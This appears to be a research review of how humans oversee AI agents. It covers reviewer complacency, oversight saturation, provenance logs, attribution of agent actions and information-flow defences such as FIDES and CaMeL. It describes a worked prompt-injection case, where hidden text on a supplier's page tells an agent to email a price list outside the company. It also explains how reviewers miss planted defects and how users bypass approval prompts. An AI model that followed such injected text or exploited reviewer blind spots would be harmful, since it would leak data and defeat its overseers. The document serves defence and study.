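Reviewers who can't read everything have to choose what to read. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise software agents. All 17 used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, and grouped the answers into themes.

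The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put effort into instructions and plans beforehand, and used four shortcuts to review the results afterwards. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, file lists and function names for anything that looked out of place. When they did not know a programming language or library well enough to judge the code, they trusted the agent. One developer ran two agents on the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed.

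Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not laziness. Agents produce more than anyone can examine, so a person who insisted on understanding everything would lose the benefit of using them. Instead, people look for a check that is good enough for the purpose. The developers adjusted their checks to the stakes. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. At first, one author saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as a way of coping, and the paper leaves open which ones are worth adopting.

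The argument shows that reviewers need shortcuts, but it doesn't show that these four work. The researchers recorded what developers said they did, but didn't count the errors the developers missed. Most of the developers also gave agents small tasks, which are easier to check afterwards than the long tasks agents now take on.

A later experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested the second shortcut. In it, 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%), even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

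Participants also judged their own reviews poorly. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

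These defects are more like corrupted conclusions than dangerous commands, because the work looked normal and someone had to reason about it to find the fault. If the team that reads 1% of its agents' new content noticed 39% of the problems in that 1%, its effective coverage would be about 0.4%.

### Complacency and rare targets

Psychologists studied similar failures in pilots, security screeners and radiologists long before AI agents existed. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on one of them, automation complacency, in 2010. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as occurring when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performs worse as a result. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the automation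 was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who did the task by hand.

People are more likely to become complacent when they have other tasks to do. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes competing tasks as an underlying cause of errors with automation in many workplaces, and suggests that busy operators may stop checking a system and rely on their earlier opinion of it. Someone who hands a task to an agent and turns to other work is in a similar position.

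A more reliable agent can be safer overall even if its overseer becomes complacent. Suppose an agent makes 10 harmful mistakes in 1,000 actions and its overseer catches half, so five get through. A better agent makes two, and its more complacent overseer catches 10%, so 1.8 get through on average. But the overseer now prevents only one mistake in every 5,000 actions, so an organisation that relies on the overseer to catch the remaining dangerous mistakes has very little protection against them.

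Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs that vigilance can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching images often miss targets that rarely appear. This is called the low-prevalence effect, or rare-target effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. They analyzed 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Earlier studies had found similar patterns in professional radiologists and airport security officers.

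When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, and they give up the search sooner. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless item changes much less, which is why false alarms usually fall as misses rise. Similarly, an agent's overseer may know that a command is dangerous when asked about it directly, but approve it when it appears in a long run of harmless ones.

People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. In a recent replication, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other, and the first group missed it more often. The researchers regularly asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained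 most of the difference in miss rates. If that also holds for agent review, shorter sessions might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

Letters on a screen are only an analogy for an agent's commands, but real reviewers may face harder conditions than people in the laboratory did. If the team's agents take one harmful action every five working days, that is one action in 3,900.

The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. That paired searching failed matters for organisations that require a second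 approver. Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch 25% if their mistakes were independent, but people who face the same stream of harmless prompts may well miss the same commands.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from scattering known targets through the search and giving feedback after each. This mainly helped people find the kinds of target that had been planted. By analogy, reviewers who practise on planted password leaks may get better at noticing leaks but not deletions. Ordinary feedback can do harm. In several studies that Caruso and colleagues describe, the rare-target effect appeared only when people received feedback, probably because most of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

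### Oversight saturation and the loss of skill

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more activity than their overseers can examine. Reviewers come to trust the system too much, approve by reflex and eventually disengage. Over time they may also lose the knowledge they need to judge the work. Because they keep approving it throughout, saturation can go unnoticed until they approve something harmful.

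The first proposed remedy is a limit on each reviewer's load, set separately for different levels of risk. The organisation tracks figures such as approvals per hour and time per decision. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation slows the process, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. With a limit of 240 actions an hour and only one hour of review a day, the example team would have to run fewer agents or decide openly which actions may go ahead without human review.

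Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents makes review harder, in addition to the amount there is to review. The user has to pursue a goal, approve individual steps and foresee their consequences at the same time, while the agent presents its work in the order and form that suit its own processing. Most requests are routine, so people answer them by habit and then fail to switch to careful analysis when an unusual one arrives. Mitchell and colleagues also write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill to judge it.

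Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make careless approval even easier. They present this as a risk and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

The evidence is strongest for the short-term part of the argument. Besides the experiments on approval and hidden defects, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people supervising an agent on manipulative websites focused on the path it had chosen and became less aware of the manipulation, although their supervision helped avoid some of it. There is much less evidence of lasting skill loss among people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays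 with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. Jarmak traces the case for regular practice to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation and calls its application to code review an analogy.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The support for them varies widely, and most of it comes from outside agent oversight.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
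|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation | An experiment with 199 people, which Jarmak rates as strong, found that such steps reduced overreliance on AI advice |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about decisions that need human judgment, and groups related actions | Indirect: users reject far more plans than single commands |
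| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks review times and plants known errors | Indirect: planted targets with feedback helped in visual search, mainly for the same kinds of target |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI | Mostly analogy with industrial automation |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Indirect: Anthropic's testers caught less in longer sessions |
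| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work | Mostly conceptual argument |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a prompt open for longer without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support to both possibilities. People with more experience of agents did not catch more defects, but participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after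 seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain, and feedback on what they had missed may also have helped.

The evidence is strongest for friction, but users may not tolerate much of it. Early studies suggest that people dislike systems that make them think harder before accepting an answer. Jarmak recommends adding friction only where a careless approval is likely and would have serious consequences, with an emergency bypass that has a named owner. The organisation should then measure delays, bypasses and workarounds as well as the detection rate, since users may avoid the checks, as many Claude Code users did by writing rules to skip prompts that had become tiresome.

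## Recording where each piece of content came from

A reviewer who can read only 1% of what agents take in needs to know which 1% to read. A provenance record helps because it links each source to the actions that followed. If a reviewer learns that a web page was wrong, they can find the sessions that read it and review only those.

A record of sources helps only after someone suspects a source or a result. At Amazon, somebody had to notice that the wiki page was outdated before anyone could look for work based on it. A good record would then have given them a short list to check instead of everything.

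### What to log for each item

An agent's harness can save the following fields every time the agent reads something. The examples come from an invented case in which a documentation page gives the wrong lifetime for a login credential.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The page's web address | Finding every session that read the page |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02, step 12 of the session | Putting reads and actions in order |
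| Content hash | A short string computed from the text | Checking whether two sessions received the same version |
| Tool | A web fetcher that returns extracts | Knowing whether the agent received the whole page |
| Transformations | Summarised at step 20, saved to memory at step 31 | Following the content after its wording changes |
| Later actions | Edited the login file at step 33 | Finding work that may need repair |

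The hash should cover the text the agent received, not the page as a person sees it. Many web pages include a date or an advertisement that changes with each visit, and any change produces a new hash, so an overseer should search by address and time as well as by hash. If the false statement also appears on other sites, only a search of the saved text will find those copies.

### Linking the entries into a graph

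These entries become more useful when the log links them. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a vocabulary for the links. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes PROV's three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. By this definition, an AI agent and the colleague who approves its work are both agents.

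The main links record that an activity used an entity, that an activity generated an entity, or that one entity derives from another. In the invented case, part of the graph would look like this:

page text → summarising → summary → editing → login file → merging → shared code

The page text, summary, login file and shared code are entities, and the steps between them are activities. The AI agent is responsible for the summary and the edit, and the colleague who approved the change is responsible for the merge. An overseer can follow the graph forwards from a bad source to find what it may have affected, or backwards from a doubtful result to find its sources.

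One step can follow another without depending on it. For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey of 71 works by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, leaves the order of steps out of its list of relations.

### Tracing a false page through 8,000 sessions

Suppose an organisation's agents run 8,000 sessions in a month. A developer then discovers that the documentation page gave the credential's lifetime as 24 hours instead of one hour. The numbers in this example are invented.

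| Question | Query | Sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| Which sessions ran? | All sessions in the month | 8,000 |
| Which received the false figure? | Sessions with a read where the source is the page and the saved text contains "24 hours" | 310 |
| Which could have put it in a file? | Of those, sessions that wrote a file after the read | 42 |
| Which files reached the shared code? | Of those, sessions whose files are part of a merged change | 9 |

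If each session contained 100,000 tokens of new content, reading all 8,000 sessions would take 42,000 hours, while reading the nine in full would take 47 hours. A reviewer could start by checking only how the nine changes handle the credential's lifetime.

The other 301 sessions may still have done harm. Of these, 268 wrote no file but may have given a user the false figure in an answer, and 33 wrote files that nobody has merged yet. The query puts the most urgent cases first, but the organisation still has to warn those users and check the unmerged files.

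The result also depends on whether the log tracks the page's content after it is reworded. Suppose that in four of the nine sessions a subagent fetched the page and gave the main agent a summary. If the log did not record that handover, it would show the subagent reading the page and the main agent writing a file, but no link between them. The last query would then return five changes instead of nine.

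Memory files can make a source even harder to trace. Suppose one of the 310 sessions saved the false figure to a memory file that every agent on the project loads. Later sessions use the figure without fetching the page, and five of them lead to merged changes. If the log records what agents write to memory and read from it, the overseer can repeat the search with the memory file as the source and find these five. Without records of summaries and memory, the overseer would find only five of the 14 affected changes and have no sign of the other nine.

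Wang and colleagues recommend that every memory item carry a history from the time the agent writes it, including its source, the time, the evidence behind it and any later revisions. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully supported handling conflicts between items or checking items against evidence.

### Comparing designs for the log

Wang and colleagues distinguish several ways to represent an agent's work. Three of them suit different questions about the false page.

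| Design | What it connects | Question it can answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured log | Events, in order of time | Which sessions fetched the page? | Often leaves out which item affected which action |
| Execution graph | Content, steps, memory items and actions | Which files may depend on the page? | Someone has to infer some of the links |
| Claim-support graph | Individual claims and passages | Does the page support this sentence? | Existing systems mostly cover retrieved documents and final answers |

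The links also differ in reliability. The harness can record automatically that a step used a file, but a person or a model has to judge afterwards whether a passage supports a claim. Wang and colleagues rate links that come from the agent itself, such as a citation in its answer, as the weakest. They advise against spending the budget on ever finer logs. If an auditor must be able to examine an agent later, they would log each step and put the remaining effort into re-running steps and having people label the evidence.

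Even a detailed harness log can miss what happens outside the harness, such as an unrelated program reading a file that an agent's script wrote. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) records file activity in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In one test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it before a separate program read it. Langfuse, a tool that logs events inside the agent application, could not trace the chain past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the software on two types of processor.

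Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of an artificial workload of repeated file and program operations. It does not record prompts or network connections, so an overseer would still need the harness log to know that the agent fetched a web page. It also deliberately records more links than necessary. When a program started by the agent ends, Agent-Warden marks the parent program as affected, even if the parent did not use the result.

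Recorders that check for running programs only at intervals can miss programs that start and finish between checks. In tests reported in *ExecWeave* (2026) on programs that lasted about 16 milliseconds, a recorder that checked every 20 milliseconds caught 18 of 30, and one that checked every 500 milliseconds caught none. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) found no system that combined low overhead, no lost records and a finished graph. An organisation should therefore test its recorder with known events before it treats a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

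*NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder that captures whole agent runs, added 4.56 seconds per run plus about half a millisecond for each call it recorded. This overhead is large for a single quick command but small for an hour-long session.

### Storage and privacy

Links and times take little space. *Proof of Execution* (2026) measured about 1.1 kilobytes for the compressed record of a run with eight events. At 10,000 runs a day, a month of records would take about 330 megabytes. Saving the content that agents read could add 10 to 100 times as much.

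Most organisations can still afford this. In the invented month, 8,000 sessions with 100,000 new tokens each would produce about 3.2 gigabytes of text, at four characters a token. Saving the full prompt at every step would multiply that by 20 if new content made up 5% of the input. The log can avoid this repetition by storing each item once and referring to it by its hash.

Privacy is harder to manage, because a full log gathers customers' documents, private messages and passwords in one place, making it a target for attackers. Wang and colleagues list several protections, including collecting less, encrypting the log, restricting access and limiting how long the organisation keeps it. One compromise is to delete the text after a few months and keep the hashes and links for longer, subject to any legal minimum retention period.

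If the text is deleted but its hash is kept, an overseer can still find sessions that received a known version of a page, but can no longer search for a sentence or re-run a step. The hash can also reveal private data. Someone who obtains the hash of a phone number can recover the number by hashing every possible phone number until one matches.

### What a signature adds

An organisation's own log begins when its agent receives the content. A signed record can extend the history back to the producer. The producer computes a hash of the content, then uses a private key to sign the hash and a description of the content's origin. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since.

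The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes Content Credentials, a standard that can cover images, video, audio and text, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*. For software, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines records of which source code and build system produced a package. These records use a format from in-toto, a framework for signed statements about each step in making software.

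A valid signature shows where content came from and that it hasn't been altered, but not that it is true or safe. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid provenance records for TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), they submitted a code change that ran automatically inside the project and planted malicious files in a shared store. The project's release process later loaded those files, which stole the credential the process used for signing and publishing. The provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository and release process because the attackers were working from inside that process.

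Better isolation could have stopped this attack. The system that built the packages did not meet SLSA's Level 3, which requires that one build cannot alter another's stored files or reach the signing key. But a developer who deliberately put a false statement in the source code would still get a valid record at Level 3. Similarly, the page with the wrong credential lifetime could carry a valid signature from its publisher. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA does not aim to determine directly whether content is trustworthy, but that missing C2PA metadata can still count against content.

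Signatures are better at exposing content published by someone posing as the real source. If Cline's releases had normally carried a record of the company's own build process, the unauthorised release would have stood out for lacking one.

Adoption of Content Credentials is hard to measure. C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of them. This is a count of organisations, so it doesn't show how much content carries the credentials. An opinion piece, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), complained that almost no photos published online had them.

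In April 2026, one developer checked the 50 most-downloaded packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* reports that only six had SLSA provenance, a signed record of how a package was built. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* suggests that trusted publishing, a related safeguard, is much more widely used, but it may have counted a different set of packages. Ordinary web pages and internal documents rarely have any signed history, so overseers have to rely on their own logs for most of what agents read.

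Signing can protect those logs too. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, a later edit or deletion breaks the chain. The organisation can also give the latest hash to an outsider, so that its staff cannot rewrite the whole chain unnoticed. Wang and colleagues found no such protection in the descriptions of the systems they compared. A log that its operator can edit is good enough for fixing bugs, but it is weak evidence about the operator's own conduct.

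### Presence in the context and influence on the result

In the invented example, there were nine sessions in which an agent read the false page and then wrote changes that were merged. The log shows that the page was in the agent's context, but not that it influenced the code. The agent might have ignored the page and found the figure elsewhere or recalled it from training.

Repairing the changes often doesn't require knowing what influenced them. A reviewer can check whether each of the nine changes assumes 24 hours and correct those that do. Influence matters more when the organisation has to decide which source to block, who was responsible, or whether hidden text redirected the agent.

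Neither finer logging nor asking the agent would settle which content influenced an action. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory it never mentions. Influence also differs from support, since a false memory can cause an action without giving a good reason for it.

A more direct test is to change the content and run the agent again. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete or replace one event and re-run the session from that point. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends a narrower version, because a full re-run is expensive and may diverge for unrelated reasons. It keeps the earlier steps fixed and changes the context only at the decision in question. For the false page, the procedure would be:

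1. Restore the context exactly as it was before the agent edited the login file.
2. Run that step 20 times and count how often the agent uses 24 hours.
3. Replace "24 hours" with "one hour" in the page, and in any summary of it, and run the step another 20 times.
4. Subtract the second share from the first.

Suppose the agent uses 24 hours in 18 of the first 20 runs and 3 of the second 20. The false figure then raised the rate by 75 percentage points, from 15% to 90%. The test needs repeated runs because hosted models can respond differently to the same prompt, even at settings meant to remove randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes this to how servers group requests and round numbers.

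With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the 40 runs use 4 million input tokens, twice the gross input of the original 39-step session. Testing the page in all nine sessions would use 36 million. An overseer who doesn't suspect any particular item might have to test 40 items in one session separately. With 20 runs for each item and 20 with nothing changed, a single decision would take 820 runs and 82 million tokens. Searching the log first and testing only the likely causes uses far fewer tokens.

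A cheaper method does not generate new actions. It takes the action that the agent actually chose and measures how much less probable a model finds it when one item is missing:

score of an item = average log-probability of the action's tokens with the full history − the same average without the item

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,349 agent sessions, each with a labelled main cause. The method ranked that cause first in 54% of them. For unsafe actions, it succeeded 85% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but only 37% when other steps came between. This is a serious weakness for tracing a page that an agent read 20 steps earlier. Some errors may be in the labels, because language models helped write them and some sessions had more than one plausible cause.

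*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) narrows the question to individual parts of an action. When an agent cancels a flight, the decision to cancel may come from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. Tracing such details separately would help with the earlier "cancel my job" problem, where a monitor could not tell whether the agent had looked up the job's name or made it up.

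In tests by Liu and colleagues, removing items one at a time took about 41 model passes per question. Their own method took three. It uses a small separate model to estimate which parts of the history matter. Their best system combined three such models and identified the right source 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for the best large commercial model they tested. They caution that the method does not establish what happened inside the agent's own model, and that it should support human judgment rather than replace it.

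Removal tests can mislead even when they are run correctly. If two pages give the same false figure, removing either one may change nothing, so both will appear harmless unless the overseer removes them together. If harm instead requires two mistakes at once, removing either one prevents it, so each appears fully responsible.

Shah handles joint causes with the Shapley value, which averages each step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial case where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. The number of combinations doubles with every added step, so the software tests only a sample of them. Shah checked the method on artificial cases with known answers and used simulated tools. Re-running a session with real tools could issue a second refund or send the same email again.

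All these tests happen after the agent has acted, and they require the original text and, ideally, the same version of the model. They come too late to stop a dangerous action during a run, so taint labels mark untrusted content as a possible influence even without proof that it had any effect.

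## Tracking untrusted content through to the agent's actions

A provenance log can show afterwards that an agent read a bad page before it acted. Taint analysis uses similar information while the agent is working to stop dangerous actions that untrusted data may have influenced. A person then has to judge only the actions the system stops.

### Labels, sinks and endorsement

The method comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that deals with where data may go after a program reads it. Ordinary access control limits who may open a file, but it does not stop someone with access from copying the contents somewhere public. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) proposed giving every piece of stored data a security class. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the least restrictive class that respects the limits on both.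 For example, a result computed from a medical record and a financial record may go only to places cleared for both kinds.

Denning wanted to stop secrets from leaking out. Taint analysis applies the same rule to bad data coming in, and uses these terms:

- A source is anything that data comes from, such as a web page, an email or a file.
- A taint label marks data as untrusted because of its source.
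- Propagation is the rule for labelling what the agent produces. An output takes the most restrictive label among its inputs, so anything based partly on untrusted data is untrusted.
- A sink is an action that untrusted data must not steer, such as sending data out or running code.
- Endorsement clears a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as allowing selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose. The equivalent step for secrets is declassification.

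Denning also distinguished explicit flows, in which a program copies or computes with data, from implicit flows, in which the data only affects what the program does. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program sets it to 0 if a is 0. Anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was 0, although the program never copied a into b. Similarly, a web page can cause an agent to send a file without any of the page's text appearing in the message.

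### One session with a web page and a file

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each item two labels. One shows whether the item is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item was, and only people on both lists may read it.

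Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the company's price list with a supplier's published prices and email the price list to Dana in finance. The supplier's page contains a hidden instruction for agents to send the file to an outside address.

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the instruction | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
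| The agent reads the price list | Trusted, finance team only | Trusted, finance team only |
| The agent fetches the supplier's page | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, finance team only |

The agent then tries to email the price list to the outside address. Sending email is a sink, so the system checks the call before it runs. Costa and colleagues describe two policies it can check. Under the trusted-action policy, the decision to act must come from a trusted context. The agent's context includes the supplier's page, which is untrusted, so the call fails. Under the permitted-flow policy, data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. The outside address is not on the finance team's list, so the call fails this check too. The system stops the email without having to find the hidden text or recognise it as an attack.

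Now suppose the agent ignores the hidden text and tries to email Dana, as the user asked. Dana is allowed to read the file, but the context is still untrusted, so the call satisfies only the permitted-flow policy. An organisation that requires both policies would block this harmless email or ask a person about it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a message through if it satisfies either policy. This avoids having to ask a person, but a hijacked agent could send Dana a different file that the user never meant to share.

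The result also depends on the order of the steps. If the agent had emailed Dana before it fetched the supplier's page, the context would still have been trusted and the call would have passed both checks.

### Why most long sessions become tainted

In an ordinary program, a line that adds two numbers uses only those two numbers, so a tracker can follow each value separately. A language model can draw on its whole context for every output, and nobody can yet trace precisely which parts affected the result, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once one untrusted page enters the context, every later tool call gets the untrusted label, even if it has nothing to do with the page. Researchers call this over-tainting or label creep. In some systems that Denning reviewed, a process likewise took on the combined class of everything it had read, and that class never went down.

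If each read has a 5% chance of being untrusted, the chance that a session is tainted after n reads is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The probability that a session with 39 reads is tainted is 1 − 0.95³⁹, or about 86%. The probability passes 50% at the 14th read.

The formula assumes that untrusted reads are spread evenly. If a team does all its web research in one session out of five, at most 20% of its sessions will be tainted, even though 5% of all reads are still untrusted. A team can count its own tainted sessions from its logs.

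Costa and colleagues measured how the simple rule affected task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging applications. An agent running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings without any checks, and 42% with the simple rule and the policies.

Dividing work among several agents reduces the problem, because each agent then has its own context and its own label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks in which agents shared up to 20 tool calls. Adding agents lowered the share of calls that carried a sensitive label, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents. But more agents also mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents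 have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

Sending messages through a coordinator made label creep worse, because the coordinator picked up the label of everything it passed on. With four sensitive calls among 20, the share of calls labeled sensitive was about five percentage points higher than with direct communication. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot prevent the loss, so agents also need a safe way to clear labels. Their simulation used no language model and counted every call labeled sensitive as a potential loss, although a real policy would allow many of them.

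### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, protects the agent's plan by fixing it before any untrusted text arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending the system, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, makes the tool calls.
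3. If the program needs information from untrusted text, a separate quarantined model extracts it. This model cannot give instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores each extracted value in a variable, with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. The interpreter uses the tags to enforce rules about where each value may go.

In the price-list example, the program would fetch the supplier's page, have the quarantined model extract the prices, compare them with the company's list, and email the list to Dana. The hidden text could reach the quarantined model, but it could change only the extracted prices, not add a step that sends the file elsewhere.

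The split between a planning model and a quarantined model is called the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. On its own, it protects the choice of steps but not the values those steps use. If the program looked up Dana's email address on an untrusted page, an attacker could replace the address. CaMeL's tags let the interpreter catch this because they would record the page as the address's source.

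According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than three lighter defences: limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's instruction after it. The paper describes the drop in task completion as comparatively modest, but Kolluri and colleagues, citing the original papers on CaMeL and FIDES, report that defences of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30%.

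CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, and noted that CaMeL's programs are usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

A fixed plan does not suit tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. A planning model cannot write a program for "do everything on my to-do list" before anyone has read the list. Much coding work has the same problem, because an agent often needs to see an error message before choosing which file to open.

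### Keeping untrusted values out of the planner's context

FIDES lets the agent plan one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would taint the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Trusted parts of the result stay visible. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague, the session runs as follows:

1. The planner calls the email tool and receives variable names in place of the untrusted text.
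2. It asks a quarantined model to summarise those variables. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
3. It calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name, taken from the user's request, and the name of the summary variable.
4. FIDES checks that the decision to send the message was made in a trusted context, then inserts the summary and sends it.

If the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, but this taints the context for the rest of the session. Alternatively, the quarantined model can give a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain a hidden instruction, so an organisation may choose to let it influence a sink, which amounts to automatic endorsement.

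Cline's agent for sorting bug reports would have been well suited to restricted answers. A quarantined model could have read each report and chosen "bug", "request" or "question" from a fixed list. If the agent had done nothing else with the report, an attacker could have made it misfile the report but not run a command.

Given correct labels and policies, FIDES guarantees that a tool call runs only if it satisfies the policy, however persuasive the injected text is. Its guarantee for secrets is narrower because it covers only explicit flows, not leaks through the agent's choices. If an agent visits a public website only when a secret number is even, someone who can see the visits learns one bit of the secret, and 20 such choices could distinguish among a million possibilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this gap and argues that such leaks can be made efficient. Costa and colleagues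 accept the gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after an agent had read something private.

This table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when not under attack. The averages weight the four settings equally.

| Setting | No checks | Simple rule with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
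| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES did worse than the simple rule on travel tasks because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the other failures were intended. For instance, several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

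In the tests, 152 injections succeeded against the agent without checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. With the checks off, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could open variables and then act on what it read. The simple rule also stopped every attack, so the advantage of FIDES over that rule is that it completes more tasks.

The zero depends on two choices the researchers made. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks by design. The test shows that the checks work with correct labels, but not that an organisation would label its own data correctly. The researchers also inspected the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful and discounted some, including all three against FIDES with checks. One reason for discounting an attack was that it changed only the text of a result and not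 the agent's actions. An overseer worried about corrupted conclusions would want to count those attacks.

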